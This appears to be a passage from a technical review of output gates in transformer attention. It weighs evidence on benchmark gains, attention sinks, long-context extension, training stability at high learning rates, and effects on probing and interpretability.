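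The 28-layer gated models scored higher on all six benchmarks that Qiu and colleagues used, by an average of 0.9 points after 400 billion tokens and 1.2 points after 3.5 trillion. The second average depends heavily on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so the increase from 34.15 to 37.80 means the gated model solved six more. On the other five benchmarks, the average gain was 0.7 points.

With 48 layers, the element-wise gate had lower perplexity, but the head-wise gate scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K, and three points higher on C-Eval. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

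### Tests by other groups

The largest independent test of benchmark scores found no clear benefit from gating. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 published changes on a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained every version on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings and no separate tuning. To measure chance variation, they trained the unmodified model with three random seeds. They averaged each version's accuracy over 12 benchmarks.

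The gated model combined a head-wise output gate with QK-Norm, which applies RMSNorm to queries and keys before the model computes attention scores. It reached 48.55%, compared with 48.29% for the ordinary model and 48.82% for a model with QK-Norm alone. Both differences could be due to chance, since the ordinary model's standard deviation across seeds was 0.21 points and there was only one gated run. The experiment therefore does not show that the gate helps or harms a model that already has QK-Norm.

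Zhao and colleagues' experiment was sensitive enough to detect a gain like the 0.9 points that Qiu and colleagues found after 400 billion tokens, because a gain that size would be more than four standard deviations. But the two studies used different benchmarks, and models trained on so little text can't do some of the tests. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the ordinary model scored 27%. The learning rate may matter even more. Zhao and colleagues used 0.0003, less than a tenth of the rates in the dense experiments above. If the gate helps mainly by making high learning rates usable, their experiment would not show the benefit.

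Single-run results like those of Qiu and colleagues can vary between runs of the same model. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their ordinary model on different hardware with the same code, data and settings, average accuracy changed by only 0.01 points, but accuracy on single benchmarks changed by up to 2.9 points. Validation loss changed by 0.015, which is more than the gate reduced it in either of the 28-layer comparisons. Changing the hardware may cause more variation than changing the seed, but in Wang's models of 10 to 350 million parameters, the loss of ordinary models still varied by 0.004 to 0.010 between seeds. The result of a single dense comparison could therefore be due to chance, but chance is less likely to favour the gate in all four dense settings.

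A lower loss also does not guarantee better answers. When Zhao and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid for each attention score, validation loss rose by only 2.4%, but average accuracy fell by 16 points. They found such discrepancies mainly among changes to attention, so a lower loss alone is weak evidence that a new attention design, including a gate, improves answers.

Softpick, the method with the highest average in their study, also lets heads contribute nothing. It subtracts the average weight, 1/n for n visible tokens, from every attention weight and sets negative results to zero. According to its creators, it eliminates attention sinks. It averaged 49.22%, and its lead over the ordinary model remained significant after correcting for the number of methods tested. In models with 3 billion parameters, Softpick still led the ordinary model by 0.95 points, but QK-Norm led the ordinary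 model by 1.4. The study did not test the gate at that size.

The gate made almost no difference at a much smaller scale. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a training recipe for small language models and tests its parts on a 70-million-parameter model. A head-wise gate alone lowered training loss from 3.247 to 3.245, while QK-Norm alone lowered it to 3.227. Grigorev doubled the gate value so that the attention output started at its usual size, as Bondarenko and colleagues did when they added gates to a trained model, so halving the output at the start cannot explain the gate's poor result. The ablation gives one result per variant, and a difference of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between seeds in Wang's models.

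Grigorev suggests that the gate may help mainly in combination with QK-Norm. All four architectural changes together lowered the loss by 0.053, slightly more than the 0.047 total of their separate reductions. But any combination of the four could have produced the extra 0.006. Zhao and colleagues tested the gate together with QK-Norm at a larger scale and did not find this benefit.

The table puts the results for next-token models side by side. A positive number means that the gated model predicted text better.

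| Model | Source | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | Grigorev | 0.002 |
| OPT-125m | Bondarenko and colleagues | 0.018 |
| OPT-350m | Bondarenko and colleagues | 0.014 |
| OPT-1.3B | Bondarenko and colleagues | −0.007 |
| 1.7B | Qiu and colleagues | 0.007 to 0.036 |
| 2B | Qwen team's 2026 study of residual sinks | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| 7B | Sun and colleagues | 0 to 0.02 |
| 15B, mixture of experts | Qiu and colleagues | 0.040 to 0.045 |

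The gated OPT-125m was also trained with extra weight decay, which may have contributed to its gain. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the smaller reduction occurred with SwiGLU feed-forward blocks and the larger one with GLU blocks. Sun and colleagues give perplexities to only one decimal place, so the actual result could be anything from no change to a reduction of 0.02.

The gains show no visible trend with model size. All the gains above 0.02 come from one team, and from either a mixture-of-experts model or a dense model trained with very large batches. The other groups tested neither condition, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the larger gains. Their results are compatible with a small benefit in ordinary dense models.

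### A learned sink term as a cheaper alternative

OpenAI's gpt-oss models give heads a way to do nothing that costs far fewer parameters. Each head has one learned number b, whose exponential joins the softmax denominator:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(s_im))

This is the imaginary token from Wang's experiments. Adding it multiplies the head's ordinary output by sigmoid(L_i − b), where L_i is the log of the sum of the exponentials of all real scores.

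Suppose b is 9 and a head can attend to 1,000 tokens, all with a score of 0. L_i is then about 6.9, and the head passes on sigmoid(−2.1), or 11%, of its output. If one token matches the query and scores 12, L_i rises to 12 and the head passes on 95%.

A sink needs a higher score to take the same share of attention in a longer text, but b is fixed. With 100,000 visible tokens that all score 0, L_i is 11.5, and the same head passes on 93% of its output even though no token matches. The model can avoid this by giving irrelevant tokens negative scores, and gpt-oss-20b may do so. Its average sink term ranges from 1.1 to 4.1 across layers. A sink term of 4.1 would take only about 6% of the attention from 1,000 tokens that score 0, but Wang measured average shares of 34% to 48% on texts of about that length. Either some heads have much larger sink terms, or irrelevant tokens score well below zero.

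In the 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, sink terms would add 32 parameters per attention layer, while the head-wise gate adds about 65,000 and the element-wise gate about 8.4 million. The question is whether the gate's extra parameters improve quality.

Wang compared the sink term with his two value gates. The table shows how much each lowered validation loss relative to ordinary attention, averaged over three seeds. He did not train 350-million-parameter models with a gate alone.

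| Added to attention | 10M | 50M | 124M | 350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink term | 0.0185 | 0.0068 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 |
| Norm gate | 0.0037 | 0.0069 | 0.0059 | – |
| Projection gate | 0.0113 | 0.0094 | 0.0091 | – |
| Sink term and norm gate | 0.0177 | 0.0106 | 0.0087 | 0.0187 |
| Sink term and projection gate | 0.0221 | 0.0133 | 0.0106 | 0.0193 |

In the smallest model, the sink term was better than either gate. At 50 and 124 million parameters, it was about level with the norm gate and slightly behind the projection gate, by 0.0026 and 0.0039. The difference at 124 million has a standard error of 0.0030, so it may be due to chance. Wang notes that Bu and colleagues, who introduced the projection gate, also found it ahead of a learnable sink at 125 million parameters. Combining the sink term with the projection gate gave the lowest average loss at every size.

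At 350 million parameters, the sink term gave reductions of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 across the three seeds, so its average gain comes mostly from one run. Both combinations did better than the sink term alone in every seed at this size. On downstream tests of the 124-million-parameter models, differences in accuracy were no larger than the variation between seeds.

Two further variants at 10 million parameters suggest that the sink term works because attention to it adds nothing to the output. Fixing the term's contribution to the denominator at 1 instead of learning it gave a reduction of 0.0160, nearly as much as the learned version. Replacing the term with a real extra token at the start of every text, with a learned value vector, gave a reduction of only 0.0025, less than its standard error.

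Wang argues that an output gate should help about as much as a sink term, since the gate cannot filter individual values. If he is right, the gain of 0.045 in the mixture-of-experts model would be hard to explain, because it is more than twice the largest average benefit of a sink term in his experiments. However, his models differ greatly from that one in size and training, and a sink term might also help a mixture-of-experts model more. Training that model with a sink term instead of the gate would settle the question.

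Fu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters using ordinary attention, sink terms or output gates. They mainly studied how evenly the heads contribute. For each head, they averaged the value of the output gate or, in the other two designs, of the sink's implicit gate. In all three designs, some heads developed high averages and others very low ones. This imbalance, which they call "head collapse", grew early in training before levelling off. It also appears in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, one model of each design.

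Fu and colleagues then added a penalty on uneven use of heads and report better performance with all three designs. So neither a gate nor a sink term alone makes a model use its heads evenly. But a head that detects something rare should stay closed most of the time, so a low average does not prove that a head is useless. Earlier studies that they cite give better evidence of waste, since researchers switched off more than a quarter of the heads without reducing accuracy.

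### Longer texts

Qiu and colleagues report the gate's largest advantage on texts longer than those in training. They took the dense models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, changed the position encoding to suit longer texts, and trained them on another 80 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000. They then extended the models to 128,000 tokens without further training, using YaRN, a method that adjusts the position encoding. The table shows scores on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether models can find different kinds of information in long texts.

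| Text length | Ordinary | Gated | Ordinary with YaRN | Gated with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 8,000 | 85.88 | 87.11 | 71.52 | 80.01 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scores 27 points higher. This is far more than any difference on the standard benchmarks, and too large to explain by ordinary variation between runs. But with YaRN, the gap is even larger at 32,000 tokens, a length at which both models had trained, and without YaRN they score almost the same at that length. Most of the gate's advantage therefore comes from making the model less sensitive to YaRN's change in position encoding, not from handling long texts better in general.

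This limits the practical benefit. Users who need only 32,000 tokens can leave YaRN off and lose nothing by using the ordinary model. For longer contexts, further training after the change might let the ordinary model recover. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and one extension method.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models rely on attention sinks to adjust the distribution of attention, and that these sinks cannot adapt to a changed position encoding without training. Gated models control the flow of information with gate values computed from the input, so the change affects them less. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of how attention sinks affect performance on longer texts.

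The formulas for the two gates support this explanation. The sink's implicit gate, sigmoid(L_i − s_i1), depends on the first token's score s_i1, which changes with the position encoding, whereas the input of an output gate contains no such score. If s_i1 fell by 3, a head that had passed on 1% of its output would pass on 17%, and many heads might do so at once.

One could test the explanation by applying YaRN to two other designs. A model with a value gate keeps most of its sink, so it should degrade about as much as the ordinary model. A model with a sink term should degrade less, because b does not depend on position.

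Without YaRN, which changes the position encoding, the ordinary model trailed the gated one by only 1.2 to 1.7 points up to 16,000 tokens and by 0.3 at 32,000. The gap should be larger if sinks made attention less precise on long texts, as Fu and colleagues argue. Qiu and colleagues themselves conclude that sinks may do no harm within the trained length.

### Up to a million tokens

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) trained models of about 1 million parameters on artificial sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768. Despite its title, it contains no measurements at a million tokens. Each sequence contained four key-value pairs among filler symbols, and the model had to return the value for one of the keys. Picking one of the four values at random would be right 25% of the time. The table shows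 averages over three seeds.

| Text length | Correct answers, ordinary | Correct answers, gated | First-token attention, ordinary | First-token attention, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 32.0% | 28.1% | 31.6% | 26.1% |
| 192 | 27.1% | 29.7% | 23.9% | 21.1% |
| 384 | 34.9% | 30.5% | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| 768 | 26.3% | 31.8% | 12.6% | 10.3% |

Neither model did much better than guessing among the four values, so the gated model's small lead at 768 tokens is little evidence of a real advantage. Gating's effect on the attention sink is also unclear. At 96 tokens, the three ordinary models put 8.9%, 40.5% and 45.5% of their attention on the first token, and that spread is far larger than the average difference between the two designs.

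Rizwan and colleagues attribute the weak effect to gates that never learned to close. After 1,500 training steps, their average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues. The experiment by Rizwan and colleagues therefore provides little evidence about gates that do learn to close. It suggests that very small or briefly trained models are poor tests of the method, and the same problem may affect some of the null results above.

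The study's clearest finding is that training the ordinary model only on the final answer, instead of on every token, reduced first-token attention from 31.6% to 4.9%. The reduced level was nearly the same in all three seeds. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 33.3%, so the sink did not help the model find the answer, at least in this task. The result also fits the no-op account, because a model that has to produce an output at every position will often have heads with nothing to contribute.

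They also conclude that a weaker sink does not make a model use all parts of a text equally well, but their evidence for this is inconsistent. They write that the gated model's accuracy at 768 tokens depended more on the answer's position than the ordinary model's did, but their table by quarters shows the opposite. The gated model found 35.7% of the answers located in the first quarter of the text and 35.9% of those in the last, while the ordinary model found 20.6% and 35.8%.

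Rizwan and colleagues plan to test Kimi K3 at seven text lengths from 4,000 to 1 million tokens, alongside an ungated model and a gated model without linear attention. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and combines 69 linear-attention layers with 24 gated layers that attend to the whole text. The researchers decided in advance to count the sink as removed if the first token receives less than 5% of attention at every length, and as still present if it receives more than 20% at any length.

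## Does gating make training more stable?

To test whether gating makes training more stable, Qiu and colleagues trained dense models with high learning rates and very large batches. The gate brought its largest gain under such conditions, where the model without it trained poorly. Gated models also trained at learning rates at which ungated ones failed, but the cause is still unclear. Several developers now use output gates in large production models and report smooth training. Those models also contain many other changes that affect stability, so they provide much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

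### Loss spikes and the learning rate

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. The loss normally falls slowly, but sometimes it jumps. Some of these loss spikes fade by themselves. In other cases the loss stays high or keeps rising, which is called divergence, and the developers have to return to an earlier checkpoint or start again.

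*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes spikes that MIST, a chemistry model, did not recover from. They occurred with several orderings of the training data and came earlier with smaller batches. Stronger weight decay only delayed them. A much lower learning rate prevented them, but training then converged more slowly and ended at a higher loss.

If a model tolerates higher learning rates, its developers don't have to choose between fast and stable training. This tolerance also makes large batches more useful. A large batch lets more machines work in parallel, but it leaves fewer steps for the same amount of text, so each step has to improve the model more.

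### Training at twice the usual rate

Deep models are more prone to instability, so Qiu and colleagues used their 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters and raised the maximum learning rate to 0.008. The gates in the table are element-wise. The runs on 400 billion tokens used batches of 1,024 sequences, and those on 1 trillion tokens used batches of 4,096.

| Training tokens | Learning rate | Model | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
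|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 0.004 | Ordinary | 7.421 | 52.04 | 32.98 |
| | 0.004 | Gated | 7.288 | 52.44 | 32.37 |
| | 0.008 | Ordinary | 9.195 | 44.28 | 15.24 |
| | 0.008 | Ordinary with sandwich normalization | 7.407 | 52.07 | 32.90 |
| | 0.008 | Gated | 7.325 | 54.47 | 36.62 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0053 | Ordinary | 7.363 | 54.44 | 32.22 |
| | 0.0053 | Gated | 7.101 | 55.70 | 36.69 |
| | 0.008 | Ordinary | Diverged | – | – |
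| | 0.008 | Gated | 7.078 | 56.47 | 39.73 |

With 400 billion training tokens, doubling the learning rate raised the ordinary model's loss by 0.21 and the gated model's by only 0.005. With 1 trillion tokens, the ordinary model diverged at the higher rate and the gated one did not. These are single runs, but the failures are far larger than the variation that other groups found between runs of the same model. The experiment is good evidence that a gate helps this type of model tolerate a high learning rate. Qiu and colleagues tried no rate above 0.008, so how far the gate raises the limit is unknown.

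Sandwich normalization also restored convergence at a learning rate of 0.008. The gated model's loss was 0.011 lower than with sandwich normalization, but this may reflect the gate's usual gain in quality rather than greater stability, because at the lower learning rate the gated model's loss was already 0.018 below the ordinary model's.

A model that can train at a high learning rate does not necessarily benefit from it. Qiu and colleagues write that gated models improve noticeably at the higher rate, but perplexity got slightly worse with 400 billion training tokens (from 7.288 to 7.325) and only slightly better with 1 trillion (from 7.101 to 7.078). Benchmark scores support their claim better. Five of the six rose in both comparisons, by up to 4.3 points on GSM8K, while HumanEval fell. The main practical benefit of tolerating a higher rate is probably a margin of safety, with perhaps some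 improvement on benchmarks.

The gate also seems to reduce loss spikes at ordinary learning rates. When Qiu and colleagues trained 28-layer models on 3.5 trillion tokens at a learning rate of 0.0045, the gated model had far fewer spikes than the ungated one. They show this with smoothed loss curves and don't count the spikes, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

*Gated Sparse Attention* reports 0.8 spikes per 100,000 steps for a model with output gates, and likewise puts the highest usable learning rate at 0.008. But it may not be an independent replication, because its figures for first-token attention, maximum activation and mean gate score are identical to those in the 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues, and separately trained models are unlikely to agree so closely.

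### Rounding errors as a possible cause

Output gates and sandwich normalization both shrink massive activations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this may explain the improved stability, because large values cause larger rounding errors in bfloat16, the format they trained in. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 8 apart near 1,053, the average maximum activation in their ordinary mixture-of-experts model, and 0.5 apart near 94, the gated model's average.

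This explanation is incomplete, because bfloat16 rounds each number separately, with an error of at most about 0.4% of that number. A large entry therefore doesn't make nearby small entries less precise, as it would in a quantization scheme with a shared scale. An error of 0.4% in a massive activation would change the result of RMSNorm by no more than about 0.4%. Serious damage would have to come from operations that add up many dimensions, such as matrix products, where a small relative error in one large term can outweigh the small terms.

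If rounding is the cause, the ordinary model should converge when the runs at 0.008 are repeated in 32-bit arithmetic. Neither the 2025 study nor the Qwen team's 2026 study of residual sinks includes this experiment, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

An indirect test by Qiu and colleagues in 2025 counts against the idea that gating stabilizes training only by removing massive activations. They clipped the output of every attention and feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, to between −300 and 300 in one run and between −100 and 100 in another. The model without gating still had trouble converging at a learning rate of 0.008. They conclude that large activations in the residual stream are not the only source of instability, and that any layer with large outputs could cause it.

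A weakness of this test is that clipping limits each block's contribution but not the sum. The 96 blocks in a 48-layer model could together still produce an entry of 9,600. But in the ordinary models examined so far, one or two early blocks produce most of a massive activation, so clipping should have reduced it considerably.

Smaller gradients are another possible explanation. The gate weakens the gradients that concentrate on sink tokens, and sandwich normalization can also change how gradients flow through a block. None of the learning-rate tests separates the effect on gradients from the effect on activations.

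### Ordinary models fail when large activations are cut off

In 2026, Qiu and colleagues clipped the residual stream itself in the 2-billion-parameter models from their residual-sink study, setting any activation beyond a limit to that limit. They used a learning rate of 0.0043, at which the ordinary model trains without trouble. The table shows the final loss.

| Limit on activations | Ordinary model | Gated model |
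|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| 100 | Diverged | – |
| 10 | Diverged | 1.960 |

The ordinary model's loss spiked often with a limit of 1,000, and the model diverged early in training with a limit of 100 or 10. The gated model trained successfully even with a limit of 10. Its final loss rose by only 0.003 and was lower than the ordinary model's loss with no limit.

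Limiting large activations can make training less stable, which suggests that they are not purely harmful. Qiu and colleagues explain the failures by outlier-driven rescaling, in which an ordinary model uses large activations to scale its attention outputs. Clipping prevents this, but a gated model can still scale the outputs with its gate. On this account, the gate improves stability mainly by giving the model a safer way to scale its heads, and the activations are smaller as a result.

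The clipping results fit this account, but they do not mean that every ungated model needs activations above 100. One ungated 7-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained with sandwich normalization had a peak activation of only 92 and slightly better perplexity than the ordinary model. Clipping may itself be harmful, since it normally passes back no gradient from entries beyond the limit. The experiment therefore shows that the gate protects a model against clipping, but not necessarily against the instabilities of normal training.

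### Dynamic Tanh with and without gates

Qiu and colleagues also tested the gate in models that replace RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

Here α, β and γ are learned. For each design, Qiu and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 and reported the best result.

Without gates, only the lowest learning rate, 0.0005, worked, and the final loss was 2.216. With output gates, the best rate was 0.002, and the loss fell to 2.041. The gated model also trained stably at 0.0043, more than eight times the rate that worked without gates. Part of the lower loss must come from the higher learning rate, because 0.0005 is very low for models of this size trained on this much text.

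Adding a second gate after each Dynamic Tanh layer lowered the loss to 1.969. A model with RMSNorm and gates in the same places reached 1.951. So gates in both places make up for most of what the model loses without RMSNorm.

This is a second controlled case in which the output gate raises the usable learning rate, and the effect does not depend on very deep models or large batches. But ungated models with Dynamic Tanh are not always unstable, since one trained well in the 7-billion-parameter experiments of Sun and colleagues. The two studies differ in model size, data and training settings, and it is not clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

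A gate can also cause instability if it has no suitable limits. Qiu and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in GatedNorm, the gate that follows RMSNorm, with tanh, SiLU or no activation function. Training diverged in all three cases when the gate had only one value per token. With a separate value for each dimension, the models trained, but their outliers behaved erratically. These tests concern GatedNorm and not the output gate, so they do not rule out output gates without an upper limit, such as the softplus gate in *K2-Horizon*. They do suggest that developers should test the stability of such gates separately.

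### Trinity Large

In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) give fewer loss spikes as a key reason for adopting element-wise output gates. Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and the published loss curve is unsmoothed. Two smaller models with the same type of gate each trained on 10 trillion tokens, also without spikes.

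The first attempts to train Trinity Large failed, however. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, began to send too many tokens to some experts and too few to others. To monitor this, the developers calculated

MaxVio = (highest load − average load) / average load

An imbalance of 0 means that all experts receive the same number of tokens. The imbalance stayed stable for some time, then rose suddenly as experts collapsed, and the loss stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate and two changes to the normalization layers each helped only temporarily.

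Short of time, Sirovatka and colleagues then made six changes at once:

- a new method of balancing the load between experts
- 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic in the linear layers
- a penalty on large output scores, known as z-loss
- an additional penalty on uneven expert use within a sequence
- six instead of three initial layers without experts
- a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence

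Because of a software error, the penalty on output scores had no effect until the developers introduced it properly during the run. They did not test the six changes separately. The gate is not one of these changes, so the failed runs presumably had it too, and it was evidently not enough to keep this model stable.

Three other design choices could explain why the final run had no spikes. The model uses sandwich normalization, which by itself stabilized training of the ordinary model in the 2025 tests. It also uses QK-Norm, mainly for stability, because attention scores tend to grow more with Muon, which optimizes most of its weights. Finally, three quarters of its attention layers attend to only a limited window of text.

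Changes in the data also helped stabilize training. For the last phase, the developers added a buffer that mixes pieces of many documents, so that a long document no longer dominates several consecutive batches. The variation in loss from step to step fell by a factor of 2.4. The data mixture changed at the same time, so the buffer may not account for the whole drop, but gating did not cause it.

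### Step 3.5 Flash

StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash has 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active, and uses head-wise gates. In three quarters of its attention layers, a token can attend only to the most recent 512 tokens. These may contain nothing useful, so StepFun chose gates to deal with the unused attention. In a comparison at 100 billion parameters, which measured benchmark quality but not stability, head-wise gates averaged 64.4 points and learned sink tokens averaged 62.5.

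*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one brief loss spike during training on more than 17 trillion tokens. In early experiments, the loss had occasionally spiked sharply and the model had not recovered. The developers traced these spikes to the Muon optimizer, which repeatedly multiplies matrices to calculate each update. In bfloat16, rounding errors in this calculation could occasionally build up into extreme values. The spikes stopped when the developers switched just this calculation to float16, which has a smaller range but greater precision.

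This makes it more plausible that rounding errors can destabilize training, as Qiu and colleagues suggest. But the errors in this case arose in the optimizer, not in massive activations in the residual stream, and a gate on the attention output would not prevent them.

The gates also did not prevent large activations in the feed-forward blocks. In the last layers, the outputs of one or two experts per layer grew rapidly while those of the other experts stayed normal. *Step 3.5 Flash* attributes the growth partly to SwiGLU and partly to Muon. Limiting the experts' weights only delayed the growth, but clipping activations inside the experts stopped it.

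The training loss was almost the same with and without these countermeasures, even as the activations exploded. A smooth loss curve therefore does not prove that a model is numerically stable. The developers recommend tracking the ratio of the largest to the median activation norm among the experts in each layer.

Neither Trinity Large nor Step 3.5 Flash has a published counterpart that lacks the gate but is otherwise identical. Their learning rates are not evidence for or against the 2025 claim either. The peak rates under Muon were 0.0008 for Trinity Large and 0.00025 for Step 3.5 Flash, but Muon scales its updates differently from AdamW, so these rates are not comparable with the 0.008 used with AdamW in the earlier tests.

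### Qwen3-Next and its successors

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models combine output gates with linear-attention layers and a zero-centred version of RMSNorm, which keeps the normalization weights from growing too large. Either of the other two changes could affect stability. Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the outliers in a finished Qwen3-Next model but did not compare its training with that of an ungated version.

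Later Qwen models keep much of this design. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that softmax layers with output gates make up a quarter of all attention layers in Qwen3.5. It illustrates the gates' effect with first-token figures from the 2025 study, not with measurements of Qwen3.5.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) presents a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer. For a token t, each Gated DeltaNet layer computes

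o_t = W_o [sigmoid(W_z x_t) ⊙ RMSNorm(y_t)]

where x_t is the layer's input and y_t the result of the linear attention. RMSNorm gives y_t a standard size before the gate scales it, so even the layer's output combines two changes that could each help with stability. The hybrid did better than a model with only softmax attention on eight of nine benchmarks. As the report itself acknowledges, this comparison does not isolate the component responsible.

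## What does gating change for people who study a model's internals?

Output gates should make a model's hidden states easier to compare and to train simple classifiers on, because the gates shrink massive activations. But they make it harder to trace how heads move information between tokens, because a head's contribution now depends on the gate as well as the attention weights and the value and output matrices.

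### Comparing hidden states

One large entry can make unrelated hidden states look almost identical. Suppose that two hidden states with 4,096 entries both have the value 640 in the same dimension, and that all their other entries are randomly 1 or −1. The products of the random entries nearly cancel out, so the cosine similarity is about

640² / (640² + 4,095) ≈ 0.99

Without the shared entry, it would be close to 0. Even a shared entry of 64 would raise it to 0.5.

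Gating alone does not make cosine similarity between tokens reliable. Massive activations occur in only a few tokens, so they distort few comparisons. If two tokens in a text of 512 have them, fewer than 1% of all pairs include either one. A residual sink distorts nearly every pair, and output gates leave residual sinks in place, as Qiu and colleagues found in Qwen3-Next.

Researchers can correct for this without changing the model by subtracting each dimension's average over many tokens and then dividing by its standard deviation. A residual sink of exactly 640 at every token would disappear after the subtraction. If it varied by about 40 between tokens, the division would bring that variation down to the same scale as in other dimensions.

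### Compression in the middle layers

Massive activations also affect measures that cover all the hidden states of a text. In many models, the hidden states in the middle layers seem to occupy far fewer directions than those in early and late layers. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace this "compression valley" to massive activations. They stack the hidden states into a matrix, compute its singular values σ_k and measure compression by the entropy

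H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, with p_k = σ_k² / Σ_m σ_m²

An entropy near zero means that almost all of the hidden states' squared length lies along a single direction.

One very long hidden state is enough to cause this. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

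σ₁² ≥ M + αR

This is because σ₁² is the largest total squared length along any one direction, and the total along the first token's direction is already M + αR. If the first of 512 hidden states is 100 times as long as each of the others, M is 10,000 and R is 511, measured in units of one other state's squared length. At least 95% of the total squared length then lies along one direction.

In six models without output gates, entropy fell and attention sinks appeared in the layers where the norm of the first token's hidden state became extremely large. To test whether this growth caused both effects, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward block of LLaMA3-8B adds at the first token. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and no sinks formed.

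A model can show compression in this sense without having discarded information about the text, because the entropy would be low even if the other 511 hidden states in the example all pointed in different directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still suggest that compression is useful for some tasks. Linear classifiers trained on the hidden states were most accurate at 25% to 75% of the model's depth, where compression was strongest, while next-token predictions kept improving up to the last layers.

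If compression causes this peak in the middle layers, the peak should be weaker in a gated model. Comparing matched models with and without gating could test this. So far, the evidence that gating reduces compression is only indirect. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports that the effective number of directions rose from 89 to 153 with gating, but it measured this in attention outputs, not hidden states.

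### Probing for the next token

A probe is a simple classifier trained on hidden states to find out what information they contain. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* uses probes to compare its gated and ungated Qwen models. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the next token.

After one pass through the training data, the probes for layers 8 to 28 did much worse on the ungated model than on the gated one. They did even worse than assigning every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the ungated model's hidden states contain little information about the next token.

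The researchers then standardized each dimension of the hidden states. This does not change which functions a linear probe can represent, because the probe's weights can absorb the scale, but it removed most of the gap. The smaller gap that remained in layers 8 to 17 vanished when they left out the first token. It also largely closed when they kept the first token but used a lower learning rate and up to five passes through the data.

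Massive activations had made the probes difficult to train, but the activations still contained the information the probes were meant to detect. The largest activation in the ungated model was 17,536, so changing one probe weight by 0.001 could change a prediction score at that token by 17.5. The largest activation in the gated model was 378, so the same weight change would change the score by less than 0.4.

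The gate therefore made information about the next token easier to extract, but there was no clear sign that it added any. The comparison covers one pair of models and one kind of information, but it is a reason to be cautious about probing results from ungated models. If the researchers did not standardize the hidden states, a probe may perform poorly because of their scale.

### What a head moves between tokens

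Researchers often follow Elhage and colleagues (2021) in dividing an attention head into two circuits. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) explains that the query-key circuit determines where a head reads, which an attention map shows directly. The value-output circuit determines what the head moves from there into the residual stream, and this is harder to interpret.

In an ungated head, this circuit is the merged matrix W_V W_O described earlier, so researchers can study it without running the model on text. For example, *Tracing Facts or just Copies* (2025) uses singular value decomposition to split this matrix into its main directions, then translates them into tokens to find what individual heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B encode.

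A head-wise gate only rescales this matrix for each query, so this kind of analysis remains useful. With an element-wise gate, whose value for dimension k at token i is g_ik, the matrix becomes a weighted sum:

W_V diag(g_i) W_O = Σ_k g_ik (column k of W_V)(row k of W_O)

Each term reads one feature of the attended token and writes along one direction of the residual stream. The terms are fixed, but the gate weights them differently for each query.

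Suppose a head attends to the name of a city and writes its country through dimension 1 and its language through dimension 2. With gate values of (0.9, 0.1), it writes mainly the country, and with (0.1, 0.9), mainly the language. The fixed matrix W_V W_O contains both, so a researcher can't determine from it alone which one the head mainly writes in a given text.

*RoVE* (2026) describes another design in which the value-output circuit varies. Between the value and output matrices, it places a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Researchers could therefore list the circuit's matrix for each distance in advance. They couldn't make such a list for an element-wise gate, because the gate depends on the current hidden state.

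Element-wise gates could also make attention heads easier to interpret. In an ungated head, rotating the value vectors and undoing the rotation in W_O leaves the output unchanged, so the head's individual dimensions have no special meaning. With a gate that scales each dimension separately, most such rotations would change the output. Training might then give single dimensions distinct functions.

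### Reading attention maps and gate values

In an ordinary model, a head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token is mostly idle. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this pattern, called an attention sink, to find dormant heads. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated their analysis on 20,000 texts and found that the strength of sinks in middle and late layers depends on the text.

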